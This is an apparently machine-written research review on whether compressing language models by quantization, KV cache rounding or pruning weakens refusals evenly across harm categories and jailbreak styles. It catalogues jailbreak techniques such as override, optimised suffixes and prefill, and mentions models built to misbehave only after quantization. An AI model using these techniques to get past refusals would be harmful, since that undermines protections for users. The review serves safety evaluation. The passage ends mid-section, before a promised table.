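# Does the safety a language model loses through compression carry over across kinds of harm and styles of jailbreak?

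## What does compression change, and what would it mean for a safety loss to transfer?

Compression makes a trained language model smaller or reduces the computation needed to run it, usually with a small loss of accuracy. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Developers usually release weights at 16 bits each, so a model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes. At 4 bits each, it takes up about 3.5 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, notes that the chat models on laptops and phones are mostly 4-bit copies, often made by third parties with a single command, and that people usually check only whether the copy is still capable.

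Compression can also change whether a model refuses a harmful request. Any test of this change uses a limited set of requests, which covers only some kinds of harm and some ways of asking. The question of transfer is whether the result also holds for other kinds of harm and other ways of asking.

### Fewer bits, fewer weights

Quantization stores numbers in fewer bits. Four bits can represent sixteen values, so a 4-bit format replaces every weight with one of sixteen levels. Suppose the levels run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1. A weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2, the nearest level, and the rounding error is −0.034. Each error is small, but rounding changes almost every weight in the model.

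Real formats set the levels separately for each small block of weights. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) describes how several of the simplest methods work. They divide each weight by the largest absolute value in its block, round the result to the nearest entry on a fixed list, and multiply by that same value when the model runs. One unusually large weight therefore makes the rounding coarser for the other weights in its block. Smaller blocks limit this damage, but more of these scaling factors must then be stored. The default format in Kaya's study uses blocks of 64 weights and takes 4.5 bits per weight, including the scaling data.

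Other methods choose the rounded values by running sample text, called calibration data, through the model to see which errors matter most. AWQ and GPTQ both work this way and are common at 4 bits. GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal computers, and it comes in levels such as Q8_0 (about 8 bits per weight), Q4_K_M and Q2_K. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) treats all three as ordinary ways to deploy a model. Two 4-bit copies of one model can have quite different rounding errors, so a safety result applies to a particular build, meaning one compressed copy with its method, bit width and software. The original is the uncompressed model that the build is compared with.

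Engineers can quantize activations and the KV cache as well as weights. *Systematic Characterization of LLM Quantization* (2025) separates weight-only methods from those that also round activations, the intermediate results a model computes as it processes text. The KV cache stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token. The model uses them to produce each new token, and storing them avoids computing them again. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text, and in long conversations it can become larger than the weights, according to *GPU-Accelerated INT8 Quantization for KV Cache Compression in Large Language Models* (2026). Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) point out in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* that quantizing the cache leaves every weight at 16 bits. The rounding error affects the stored keys and values instead. *RTP-LLM* (2026),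 an account of Alibaba's software for running models at scale, lists weight-only and KV cache quantization side by side. A serving system can use both at once, so a safety change in such a system could come from either.

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero, and sparsity is the share of weights removed this way. *CAST* (2025) distinguishes three patterns. Unstructured pruning removes the individual weights that seem least useful, which preserves performance well but is hard to turn into speed on standard hardware. Structured pruning removes whole units, such as neurons or attention heads, so the model runs faster but loses more quality. Semi-structured pruning removes a fixed number of weights from every small group, for example two of every four. Graphics chips can use this regular pattern to run the model faster, but *SpenseGPT* (2026) reports that the rigid 50% sparsity of the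 two-of-four pattern causes a noticeable drop in accuracy unless the model is then trained a good deal more.

SparseGPT and Wanda, two widely used pruning methods, select which weights to remove by estimating each weight's importance from a small calibration set, typically a sample of the model's pretraining text. *Reservoir of Importance* (2026) notes that such a small sample may not represent everything the model has learned. A sample of pretraining text could easily leave out refusals of harmful requests, because models mostly learn to refuse them after pretraining.

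### Refusals and ways around them

After its first training, a language model continues any text, harmful or not. Developers then train it to decline harmful requests, commonly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (which rewards replies that people prefer) or direct preference optimization (which trains on pairs of better and worse replies). The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines.

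Ordinary quality checks can miss a change in that rate. The usual check is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a sample of text. When Xu and colleagues quantized the KV cache of Mistral-7B to 4 bits, perplexity rose by only 3%, yet the model complied with 15.2% of the requests it had previously refused. That loss was accidental, but Egashira and colleagues showed that an attacker can also design a model to seem harmless at full precision and misbehave once a user quantizes it. The subject here is accidental loss, because in the deliberate case the attacker chooses which behaviour goes wrong.

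Two features of a harmful request matter for transfer: its harm category, which is the kind of damage at stake, and its jailbreak style, which is the technique (if any) that the user applies to get past a refusal. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as independent, since testers can apply the same technique to any harmful aim and try many techniques on each aim. The benchmark, from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers eleven harm categories, including violent crime, indiscriminate weapons, hate, defamation, privacy and self-harm. Other benchmarks divide harm differently, so "cybercrime" in one may not cover the same requests as "cybercrime" in another.

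The main jailbreak styles are these:

- Role play and fiction: the user gives the model a character to play or places the request inside a story.
- Persuasion: the user argues that an answer would be justified.
- Wrappers: the user asks for the content inside a fixed structure, such as a form or a piece of code.
- Encoding and perturbation: the user changes the spelling, script or format of the request and keeps its meaning.
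- Override: the user instructs the model to disregard its rules.
- Optimised suffixes: a search program finds a string of characters that makes compliance more likely when it follows the request.
- Multi-turn escalation: the user approaches the aim over several messages.
- Forced start, or prefill: the tester writes the first words of a compliant reply and lets the model continue.

The boundaries between jailbreak styles are partly a matter of convention. Maple and colleagues classify each attack by its dominant mechanism. Most attempts in the conversations analysed in *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) had several labels, because users combine techniques. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) likewise describes attacks along four overlapping axes, one of which is the misuse of tools by AI agents. A shift reported "under role play" may therefore be partly due to persuasion.

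### Who decides that a model complied?

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils, with or without a jailbreak. Researchers disagree about what counts as fulfilling a request. Maple and colleagues found that some studies count any reply without an explicit refusal, some require a real attempt at an answer, and others require the harmful aim to be met. *EvalSafetyGap* does not compare published success rates for multi-turn attacks because the studies differ in their requests, turn limits, judges and stopping rules.

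The simplest judge is a keyword search for stock refusal phrases. Kaya explains that it fails under a forced start because the tester has already written the part of the reply where those phrases would appear. A second language model can instead judge the whole reply. On one Q4_K_M build of Mistral-7B, Kadadekar found that the refusal rates from these two methods differed by 65 percentage points.

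Human labels are the usual reference, but they cost far more than a model judge. In Kaya's forced-start tests of three small chat models, the model judge and the human labels agreed on 78%, 81% and 90% of replies, but the disagreements were lopsided. For the 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B, harmful replies rose by 6.2 points according to the judge and by 19.4 according to the human labels, with a wide interval of 6 to 33. Many replies hit a length limit just as they began to comply, and the human labeller was more likely than the judge to count those as harmful.

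Subtracting the original's rate from the build's cancels only part of a judge's error. Suppose a judge misses a share *m* of compliant replies and wrongly flags a share *f* of safe ones. If the true compliance rate is *p*, the measured rate is *f* + (1 − *m* − *f*)*p*. Subtraction removes the first *f*, but the factor (1 − *m* − *f*) remains and shrinks every difference. The judge in Maple and colleagues' benchmark missed 16.4% of violating replies and flagged 37.9% of safe ones, which gives a factor of about 0.46, so a true rise of 10 points would appear as 4.6 points. If the error rates also vary between categories or styles, which Maple and colleagues consider possible, equal true changes will look unequal.

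### The shift, and three grades of transfer

Call each combination of a harm category *c* and a jailbreak style *a* a cell, and count plain requests as one of the styles. The shift in a cell is

Δ(*c*, *a*) = (compliance rate of the build) − (compliance rate of the original),

with both rates on the same prompts. A positive shift means that the build complies more often. Studies that report refusal rates have the opposite sign.

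A shift is a net figure that greatly understates how many individual replies change. Kaya found that 8-bit builds changed the judged label on 3% to 10% of forced-start prompts, even though their overall rates did not move measurably. About as many replies changed from refusal to compliance as from compliance to refusal. Xu and colleagues instead measure the share of the original model's refusals that turn into compliance. This measure ignores changes in the other direction, so it can be well above zero even when the shift is zero.

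Here, transfer is the degree to which a shift in one cell also appears in others for the same build. (The jailbreak literature also uses the word for an attack that works on several models.) Suppose a build's compliance with plain cybercrime requests rises by 8 points. Under full transfer, its compliance also rises by about 8 points for plain hate speech requests and for cybercrime requests under role play, so a tester could rely on a single cell. Under partial transfer, both also rise, but by different amounts, say 3 and 15 points, so testing one cell would show the direction of the change but not its size. With no transfer, the first shift does not predict the others, which might be zero and −6 points, so each cell would need its own test.

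### Alike on which scale?

To say whether safety losses are alike, we have to choose how to measure them. The table compares three invented cases by the difference in compliance rates in percentage points, the ratio of those rates, and the ratio of the odds (the compliance rate divided by the refusal rate).

| Original complies | Build complies | Difference | Ratio of rates | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
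| 2% | 10% | 8 points | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 68% | 8 points | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 89% | 29 points | 1.5 | 5.4 |

If the first two rows were two harm categories, the shift would transfer fully when measured in points, but the odds would rise 5.4-fold in one category and 1.4-fold in the other. In the first and third rows, the odds rise by the same factor, but the shifts differ by 21 points.

Medical statisticians know this problem well. *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a treatment that cuts the risk of stroke to 0.6 times its former level in two groups of patients. The ratio is the same in both groups, but the risk falls by 0.6 percentage points in the low-risk group and by 8 points in the higher-risk group. When the starting rates differ, a non-zero effect cannot be equal on both scales, because adding the same number of points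 to two different rates produces different ratios. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* gives the general rule that when both the treatment and the grouping variable affect the outcome, the effect will differ between groups on at least one of the two scales.

Percentage points give the number of extra harmful replies per hundred requests, and the shift over a whole test is the average of the cell shifts, weighted by the number of prompts in each cell. That average can hide cells that move in opposite directions. Odds are better for judging whether compression had an equally strong effect in every cell. Suppose every request has a score, the model complies when the score passes a threshold, and compression shifts all scores by the same small amount. Few requests lie near the threshold when the model complies with 2% of them, and many do when it complies with 60%.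 If the scores follow a logistic curve, the same shift moves about twelve times as many requests across the threshold in the second case. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, advises researchers to name their scale before they estimate anything, which at least stops them from picking a scale afterwards to get the verdict they want.

A model's compliance rate cannot fall below zero (a floor effect) or rise above 100% (a ceiling effect), so near either limit even a real change in its tendency to comply barely shows. This is a problem with blunt request sets such as AdvBench, which many uncompressed models refuse almost without exception. *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor* shows in simulations that as answers pile up at a limit, the measured difference between two groups shrinks to zero, the confidence interval narrows,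 and the groups pass tests for equivalence. A tester could mistake that for firm evidence that compression did no harm.

Starting rates vary considerably between harm categories. Maple and colleagues report that eight open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) gave unsafe replies to 1.56% of plain requests about violent crime and 20.31% of those about sexual content. Under jailbreaks the rates were almost equal, at 16.67% and 17.67%, so the first rose by 15.1 points and the second fell by 2.6. Most of the contrast between these changes comes from the different starting rates. Maple and colleagues remark that categories with a high starting rate have less room to move, but a 20% rate could still rise by 80 points, so a hard ceiling cannot be the whole explanation. These figures compare plain with jailbroken prompts, but the same arithmetic applies when comparing compressed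 models with their originals, so a change in points is hard to interpret without the original's rate.

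## Does ordinary compression weaken refusal in every model and format?

Ordinary compression does not weaken refusal in every model and format. Some 4-bit builds refuse harmful requests about as often as their originals, some refuse more often, and others lose most of their refusals. The outcome depends on the model, the compression method and which of the model's numbers the method rounds.

### Weight quantization: the same bit width, very different losses

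Kadadekar's audit of June 2026 found some very large losses. It covers six small models: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-2. Kadadekar tested each model in GGUF levels from Q8_0 down to Q2_K, and all but one in both AWQ and GPTQ at 4 bits. The audit has 51 combinations of model and format, made up of 45 compressed builds and six baselines. Each baseline is the 16-bit original where the audit had one, and otherwise the most precise build available.

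Every build received the same 735 quality prompts and 468 safety prompts. The quality scores include BERTScore, which compares an answer with a reference answer by meaning, and ROUGE-L, which compares them by shared wording. The safety prompts include plain harmful requests from AdvBench, jailbreaks, and tests of truthfulness and social bias.

Kadadekar calls a build a "hidden danger" if its quality drops by no more than 2 percentage points (or improves) while its refusal rate falls by at least 10. Someone who checked only quality would approve such a build. Nine builds met this definition. A tenth, the Q2_K build of Mistral-7B, missed it because its quality fell by 2.1 points.

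| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |
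| Mistral-7B (near miss) | Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 |

Seven of the nine are AWQ or GPTQ builds, even though the audit contains only eleven such builds. The AWQ and GPTQ builds of Qwen2.5-1.5B lost quality and refusals together, so a quality check would catch them. That leaves Qwen2.5-7B as the only model that did well under both methods.

Q4_K_M also stores weights in about 4 bits, but none of the six Q4_K_M builds changed its refusal rate by more than 2.7 points, as scored by the language model gemma3:12b. Kadadekar still rejected one of the six after the full set of safety checks. The largest changes scored by the same model were 8.2 points at Q3_K_S and 16.4 at Q2_K.

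Of the smaller losses in the table, the 2.7 points at Q4_K_M could be noise, but the 12.3 points probably are not. All the refusal changes listed are multiples of 1/220, so the refusal score seems to use 220 prompts per build, and a fall of 12.3 points is a net loss of 27 refusals. In Kaya's forced-start tests, where many replies were close to the boundary between refusing and complying, 4-bit builds changed up to about a fifth of the labels. If a fifth of 220 labels changed at random, equally often in each direction, the net change would have a standard deviation of about 3 points. The 12.3-point fall is about four times that, while the 2.7-point fall is within it.

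The exact size of the largest losses is less certain. The table uses the audit's direct refusal score, but by the judge's labels, no GPTQ build changed by more than 51.4 points and no AWQ build by more than 56.8, so the 68-point figure depends partly on the scoring method. The quality of Llama-3.2-1B also rose by 8 points, which is odd because rounding a model's weights should not improve it that much. Kadadekar ran the GGUF, AWQ and GPTQ builds in three different programs. A difference between the programs, such as in how they format prompts, could have affected both quality and refusals.

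A second judge supports the main result. Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 replies and agreed with gemma3:12b on 89.9% of them, and on 91.1% of the AdvBench replies. None of the ten builds in the table changed class under its labels. But both judges are language models and may share blind spots. The audit also covers only models up to the 7B class, single-turn conversations and English prompts.

### Losses when the weights stay at 16 bits

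Xu and colleagues rounded only the KV cache, in eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. They used 1,894 prompts from five test sets: AdvBench and HarmBench (520 and 320 harmful requests), XSTest (450 requests, 250 of which only look dangerous), IFEval (541 tests of whether a model follows formatting instructions) and 63 prompts of their own. No bit width was safe for every model. Qwen-2.5-7B began to lose refusals at 6 bits, while Gemma-2-9B still refused 98.3% of AdvBench requests at 3 bits but only 8.1% at 2 bits.

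Because these breaks are so sharp, we can test transfer by checking whether a model breaks at the same bit width on different request sets. Xu and colleagues report refusal rates on AdvBench and HarmBench at 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits. The table lists the first of these widths at which each model's refusal rate falls by at least 10 points.

| Model | First width with a 10-point fall, on both sets | AdvBench refusals, 16-bit → that width | HarmBench refusals, 16-bit → that width |
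|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 bits | 99.0% → 10.0% | 62.5% → 18.1% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3 bits | 93.8% → 47.7% | 51.9% → 32.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 bits | 96.9% → 55.8% | 63.1% → 35.3% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 3 bits | 91.9% → 74.6% | 44.1% → 33.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 2 bits | 63.1% → 17.7% | 35.6% → 18.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 bits | 72.7% → 6.5% | 37.5% → 6.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 bits | 93.1% → 40.6% | 65.3% → 34.7% |
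| Gemma-2-9B | 2 bits | 99.0% → 8.1% | 72.8% → 13.4% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2 bits | 98.1% → 49.2% | 63.4% → 50.0% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 2 bits | 94.8% → 12.9% | 50.6% → 24.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2 bits | 98.8% → 1.5% | 66.9% → 8.8% |

The two sets give the same width for all eleven models. Refusal rates fall by more points on AdvBench, mainly because the original models refuse more of its requests and so have more refusals to lose. At 2 bits, for example, Mistral-7B's refusal rate falls by 45 points on AdvBench and 17 on HarmBench, but the share of its original refusals that turn into compliance is almost the same, at 80.2% and 82.5%. This is good evidence that a severe loss carries over from one collection of plain requests to another, but it isn't evidence about jailbreaks, because both sets contain only direct requests.

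Mild losses are harder to compare. If we instead count a loss when a model complies with at least a tenth of the requests it used to refuse, the loss appears one tested bit width earlier on HarmBench than on AdvBench in seven of the eleven models. But much of this reflects replies changing in both directions. At 3 bits, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 12.0% of the HarmBench requests it had refused before compression, yet its overall refusal rate rose from 65.3% to 76.6%. At 4 bits, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its AdvBench refusals, but its refusal rate fell by only 1.2 points, because about 50 of the 520 replies changed from refusal to compliance and about 44 changed the other way.

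Results on the remaining test sets are rougher. On the unsafe half of XSTest, Qwen-2.5-7B again lost most of its refusals at 4 bits and Gemma-2-9B at 2 bits, but Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small-24B and Yi-1.5-34B kept more than half of theirs even at 2 bits. The safe half shows that a damaged model can also refuse too much. At 2 bits, Yi-1.5-9B largely stopped distinguishing safe requests from unsafe ones. It complied with 54.9% of the unsafe requests it used to refuse and refused 85.2% of the safe ones, up from 2.0%.

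The 63 hand-written prompts are too few to show at what precision a mild loss begins. Phi-3.5-mini, for example, lost five of its 18 direct refusals at 4 bits, and each refusal accounts for more than five percentage points. The IFEval results cover only Qwen-2.5-7B, which passed 69.5% of the formatting tests at 16 bits, 59.9% at 8 and 16.8% at 6. On the small hand-written set, it lost 28% of its refusals at 6 bits and 83% at 5, so its ability to follow instructions broke down at a slightly higher precision than its refusals did.

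Most of these results come from simulated rounding, but the problem also appears in software that companies use. Xu and colleagues served Qwen-2.5-7B with vLLM, a popular program for running language models, and stored the cache in a standard 8-bit floating-point format called e5m2. The model refused 69 of 100 AdvBench requests, down from 99. With e4m3, another 8-bit format, it refused 93. Evenly spaced 8-bit levels caused almost no loss in simulation, and the conference version of the study reports a loss roughly 150 times as large under e5m2. This is because e5m2 uses most of its bits to cover a wide range of sizes and leaves only two for the digits of each number. The label "8-bit" therefore describes a build's precision poorly.

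Refusal can be just as sensitive to compressed activations as to compressed weights. In *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept all weights at 16 bits and approximated the activations by rounding them, setting the smallest ones to zero, or replacing some of the model's functions with simpler polynomials, which helps when a model has to work on encrypted data. The original Llama-3.1-8B complied with one of the 520 AdvBench requests. The two rounding methods raised compliance to 42% and 33% with 8-bit activations, and to 55% and 47% with 4-bit activations. The polynomials raised it to between 21% and 58%.

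A model can be robust to one kind of rounding and fragile under another. Llama-3.1-8B lost under 1% of its AdvBench refusals when Xu and colleagues stored its cache in 4 bits. Qwen2.5-7B was robust to AWQ and GPTQ in Kadadekar's audit but was the most fragile of the eleven models in the cache study. A serving system that rounds weights, cache and activations together needs to be tested with that combination.

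### Can quality scores or internal probes give a warning?

Developers would like to avoid a separate safety test for every build, and they could if the quality scores they already have tracked safety. Kadadekar correlated quality with safety across the builds of each model, for 36 pairs of measures. In every pair, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others.

Chance alone would split about 35 of the 36 pairs. If quality and safety were unrelated, each model's sign would be like a coin toss, and all six would agree in only about one pair in 32. The result is therefore consistent with no dependable link between quality and safety, but it does not show that better quality goes with worse safety in any model. The nine hidden dangers are much stronger evidence, because each would have passed a quality check.

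Perplexity also doesn't reliably predict loss of refusal. With a 3-bit cache, Yi-1.5-9B's perplexity rose by only a quarter, from 5.3 to 6.7, while its refusal rate on AdvBench fell by 17 points. Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity rose almost fivefold, also at 3 bits, from 6.4 to 31, but the model refused slightly more often. Perplexity does reveal complete breakdowns, as with Qwen-2.5-7B, where it jumped from 6.5 to about 1,800 at 6 bits.

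Zhang and colleagues found the clearest evidence that safety can degrade while perplexity barely changes. When they set the smallest quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's activations to zero, perplexity rose only from 8.05 to 8.09, but the model complied with 28.9% of AdvBench requests. With half of the activations zeroed, it complied with 57%, and perplexity was still only 8.57. With nine tenths zeroed, perplexity rose above 200 and compliance fell to almost zero because the model no longer produced meaningful text, so a low attack success rate doesn't always show that a model is refusing.

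To see how general this is, Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the activations of ten models and searched for the noise level that most increased compliance with harmful requests. Compliance rose in all ten. In Llama-2-7B it went from 1.3% to 56.7% while perplexity moved from 7.84 to 7.91, and in Qwen2.5-32B it went from zero to 37.5% with a similarly small change in perplexity. Because of the search, these figures are worst cases, and in some models the chosen noise also raised perplexity substantially. Llama-3.1-8B reached 69% compliance with a perplexity of 14.8, almost double the original's.

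Kadadekar also looked inside the models for a warning sign, using four probes on the eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds and their six originals:

- Entropy of the first token, or how uncertain the model is about the first word of its reply. The change did not distinguish the dangerous builds from the others.
- The refusal direction, a pattern in the activations that other research has linked to refusing. It was almost unchanged in every build (a cosine similarity above 0.97, where 1 means identical), including those that had lost most of their refusals.
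- Calibration, or how the model spreads its confidence over possible answers. This was no help either.
- Rounding error in "safety neurons", the 5% of neurons in each layer that react most differently to harmful and harmless prompts. They absorbed 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this was equally true of builds that kept their refusals.

With only eleven compressed builds, a moderately useful probe could easily have fallen short of statistical significance. But the refusal direction result is hard to attribute to the small sample, because a build can lose over half its refusals while the direction stays nearly intact.

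The wording of the remaining refusals did help identify dangerous builds. An intact model tends to open its refusals with the same few phrases. In the dangerous builds, the openings became more varied and the refusals longer. Kadadekar combined four such features into a score that flagged all ten builds in the first table and cleared 23 of the 45 builds. The score's weights were fitted to the same 45 builds, so it may do worse on new ones, although it still worked when Kadadekar refitted it leaving out one build at a time. It also saves less work than it seems to, because the tester has to send the build harmful requests to obtain the refusals, and could then count them directly.

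### Where audits disagree about the direction

The sources so far mostly report weaker refusal after compression, but others find no change or more refusals. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, tested six models with 1 to 8 billion weights on 100 harmful requests. They quantized each model to 8 bits and to NF4, a 4-bit format that needs no calibration data, and pruned each by removing the smallest 10% or 20% of its weights. They conclude that compression systematically weakens a model's safeguards.

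Their own figures do not support that. For each build, they report how many of the 100 replies changed between refusing and complying, and how many refusals turned into compliance. Subtracting the second number from the first gives the number of new refusals.

| Model | NF4 (4-bit): refusals lost / gained | 20% pruned: refusals lost / gained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 / 16 | 14 / 10 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4 / 1 | 2 / 4 |
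| Phi-3.5-mini | 10 / 12 | 10 / 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 / 4 | 7 / 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 / 4 | 4 / 7 |
| Mistral-7B | 9 / 9 | 7 / 5 |

Of the 24 builds, the refusal rate rose in twelve, stayed the same in six and fell in six. The largest fall was 5 points, and with 100 prompts none of the falls is distinguishable from chance. The individual reversals still matter to anyone who relies on a particular refusal, but they do not amount to a general weakening of refusal. Pruning lowered refusal rates no more than quantization did, although 20% pruning is mild compared with the 50% sparsity that fast hardware formats use.

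The results only partly support Li and colleagues' further argument that larger models hold up better. Under NF4, Llama-3.1-8B had 6 changed replies and Llama-3.2-1B had 21, but Gemma-2-2B, the second-smallest model, had the fewest (5), and Mistral-7B had 18. In the cache study, the 9-billion-weight Gemma held up until compression reached 2 bits, as did the 72-billion-weight Qwen.

Li and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if its first 64 tokens contain words such as "sorry", "illegal" or "dangerous". A reply that gives a warning and then helps would therefore count as a refusal, which could hide real losses. They found that Llama-3.2-1B's refusal rate rose by 11 points under NF4, while Kadadekar found that it fell by more than 60 points under AWQ and GPTQ. The counting method probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the two studies also used different methods, prompts and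 software.

In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), AWQ and GPTQ did little harm to safety on English prompts from the jailbreak test set MultiJail, even though both methods choose their rounding from calibration text that may contain no refusals. The share of safe replies from Gemma-7B rose by 0.7 points under AWQ and 0.5 under GPTQ. For Llama-3.1-8B it fell by 2.6 and 4.6 points, with standard deviations of about 3 points. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) likewise detected no rise in harmful replies from fine-tuned models loaded in 4 bits. Averaged over four languages, the change was +0.2 points, with an interval from −1.2 to +1.5.

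The clearest increase in caution comes from Kaya, who found that a 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of held-out jailbreak prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds of the same model refused 21 to 23 percentage points less often than the original. These results don't contradict each other, because the builds and prompts differed, but someone who had read only one would wrongly expect the other to show a change in the same direction. Kaya attributes such differences to the specific pattern of rounding errors in each build, and cites an earlier audit of 66 quantized builds in which no method was consistently the safest.

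All of these models are small or fairly old. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a large, recent open-weight model with 501 billion weights that supports FP8 (an 8-bit floating-point format) and NVFP4 (a 4-bit one). According to the report's summary, the model refuses harmful requests or steers away from them 88.9% of the time and complies with 81.5% of harmless requests. These overall rates are not broken down by format, so they do not show whether the 4-bit version refuses as often as the 16-bit one. They are also averages over harm categories and conversation turns, so even a breakdown by format could hide opposite changes in different categories.

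## Is the loss the same in every category of harm?

Few studies of compressed models report refusals separately for each kind of harm. The most detailed figures come from a pruning study in which results for five categories changed in the same direction and by similar amounts. For quantization, the main scores by category come from a multiple-choice test, which does not measure refusal. The evidence is better that a quantized model's safety loss looks much smaller when many of the test requests never called for a refusal.

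### Five categories in a pruned Llama-2

Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, pruned three chat models with 7 billion weights each: Llama-2 Chat, Vicuna 1.3 and Mistral Instruct v0.2. They used Wanda, which gives every weight the score

S_ij = |W_ij| × ‖X_j‖₂.

W_ij is the weight connecting input *j* to output *i*. ‖X_j‖₂ is the norm of that input, a measure of its size over all the tokens of the calibration text. A weight of 0.1 on an input with norm 20 scores 2, while a weight of 0.5 on an input with norm 2 scores 1, so Wanda would remove the larger weight first. Wanda compares only weights that feed the same output and sets the lowest-scoring share of them to zero.

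Hasan and colleagues pruned lightly, removing 10%, 20% or 30% of the weights in the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, and did no retraining. These layers hold about a third of Llama-2's weights, so removing 20% of them removes only about 6% of the whole model. The researchers also tried pruning the other layers and the entire model, and focused on attention because pruning it improved safety the most. Their main result is therefore the best of three variants and probably overstates the safety gain a little.

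Their test set has 225 harmful tasks, 45 in each of five categories: misinformation, cybercrime, hate speech, substance abuse and other unlawful behaviour. They also graded the tasks by severity, which is the main subject of *HarmLevelBench* (2024). They placed each task in all ten jailbreak templates, which makes 2,250 prompts. Four templates use role play, three distract the model with a different task, and three claim special privileges.

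A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled the replies. Its labels matched the human ones on all 59 validation examples, although a judge with an error rate of a few per cent could also get all 59 right. Any attempt at the task counted as a successful jailbreak, even if the answer was wrong or irrelevant.

Llama-2 became safer at first. At 20% sparsity its refusal rate rose by an average of 8.5 points over the five categories, and at 30% it fell below the original's. The final version of the study plots the category results, while an earlier version lists a refusal rate for every category and template. Averaging the earlier figures over the ten templates gives this table, in per cent:

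| Category | Original | 10% sparsity | 20% sparsity | 30% sparsity | Change at 20% | Change at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 69.6 | 73.3 | 74.2 | 63.3 | +4.7 | −6.2 |
| Misinformation | 38.0 | 40.9 | 46.4 | 36.4 | +8.4 | −1.6 |
| Cybercrime | 72.0 | 75.6 | 78.2 | 62.2 | +6.2 | −9.8 |
| Substance abuse | 74.9 | 77.6 | 79.8 | 70.2 | +4.9 | −4.7 |
| Unlawful behaviour | 58.0 | 62.7 | 65.8 | 56.2 | +7.8 | −1.8 |

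The average rise at 20% is 6.4 points here and 8.5 in the other version, so the two versions probably used different replies or labels. In both, Llama-2 refused misinformation requests least often.

At 20% sparsity, the changes are similar across categories. The refusal rate rose almost twice as many percentage points for misinformation as for hate speech, but it started much lower. The odds of refusal rose by a factor of 1.26 for hate speech and 1.41 for misinformation, with the other three categories in between. Each rate is based on 450 prompts, so the difference between two categories' changes has a standard deviation of about 4 points if the replies are independent. Chance could easily produce the largest gap in the table, 3.8 points, especially since the 450 prompts reuse only 45 tasks.

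The changes at 30% are less even. Cybercrime lost 9.8 points, and its odds of refusal fell to 0.64 times their original value. Misinformation lost 1.6 points, and its odds fell to 0.94 times their original value. This gap is a little under two standard deviations and is the largest of ten possible comparisons between categories, so it is weak evidence of a real difference. It would still matter in practice, because a tester who checked only misinformation would have reported almost no loss.

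The parallel changes call for caution because all five categories share the same ten templates, and pruning seems to affect how the model handles the template. Hasan and colleagues found that pruned models paid more attention to the harmful request and less to the text around it, in every category and at every severity level. The size of this effect depended heavily on the template. If pruning mainly makes a model attend less to jailbreak text, the categories will change together regardless of how the model handles different harms.

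The refusal rates fit this explanation. At 20% sparsity, the changes for individual templates ranged from −4.0 to +21.8 points, a far wider range than for the categories. Without a template, the original model refused 193 of the 225 tasks, the 20% build 201 and the 30% build 195, so the loss at 30% appeared only in jailbroken prompts. Plain requests also left little room for improvement in three categories, because the original model already refused all 45 hate speech tasks, 42 of the cybercrime tasks and 43 of the substance abuse tasks. Of the eight extra refusals at 20%, five were for misinformation and three for unlawful behaviour.

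Vicuna also refused more often after light pruning, while Mistral barely changed. Hasan and colleagues conclude that pruning strengthens whatever safety training a model already has. A floor effect is another possible explanation, since Mistral refused no tasks in some categories. Three models are too few to decide between these explanations.

### The same templates on AdvBench

Hasan and colleagues also tested Llama-2 on AdvBench with 5,720 prompts, eleven times the benchmark's 520 requests, so they presumably used each request both plain and in the ten templates. The original model failed to refuse only 21 of these prompts (0.4%), compared with 37.5% of the jailbroken prompts for the team's own tasks.

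The next table compares the AdvBench failures with those expected if pruning multiplied the odds of compliance by the same factor on AdvBench as on the 225 tasks.

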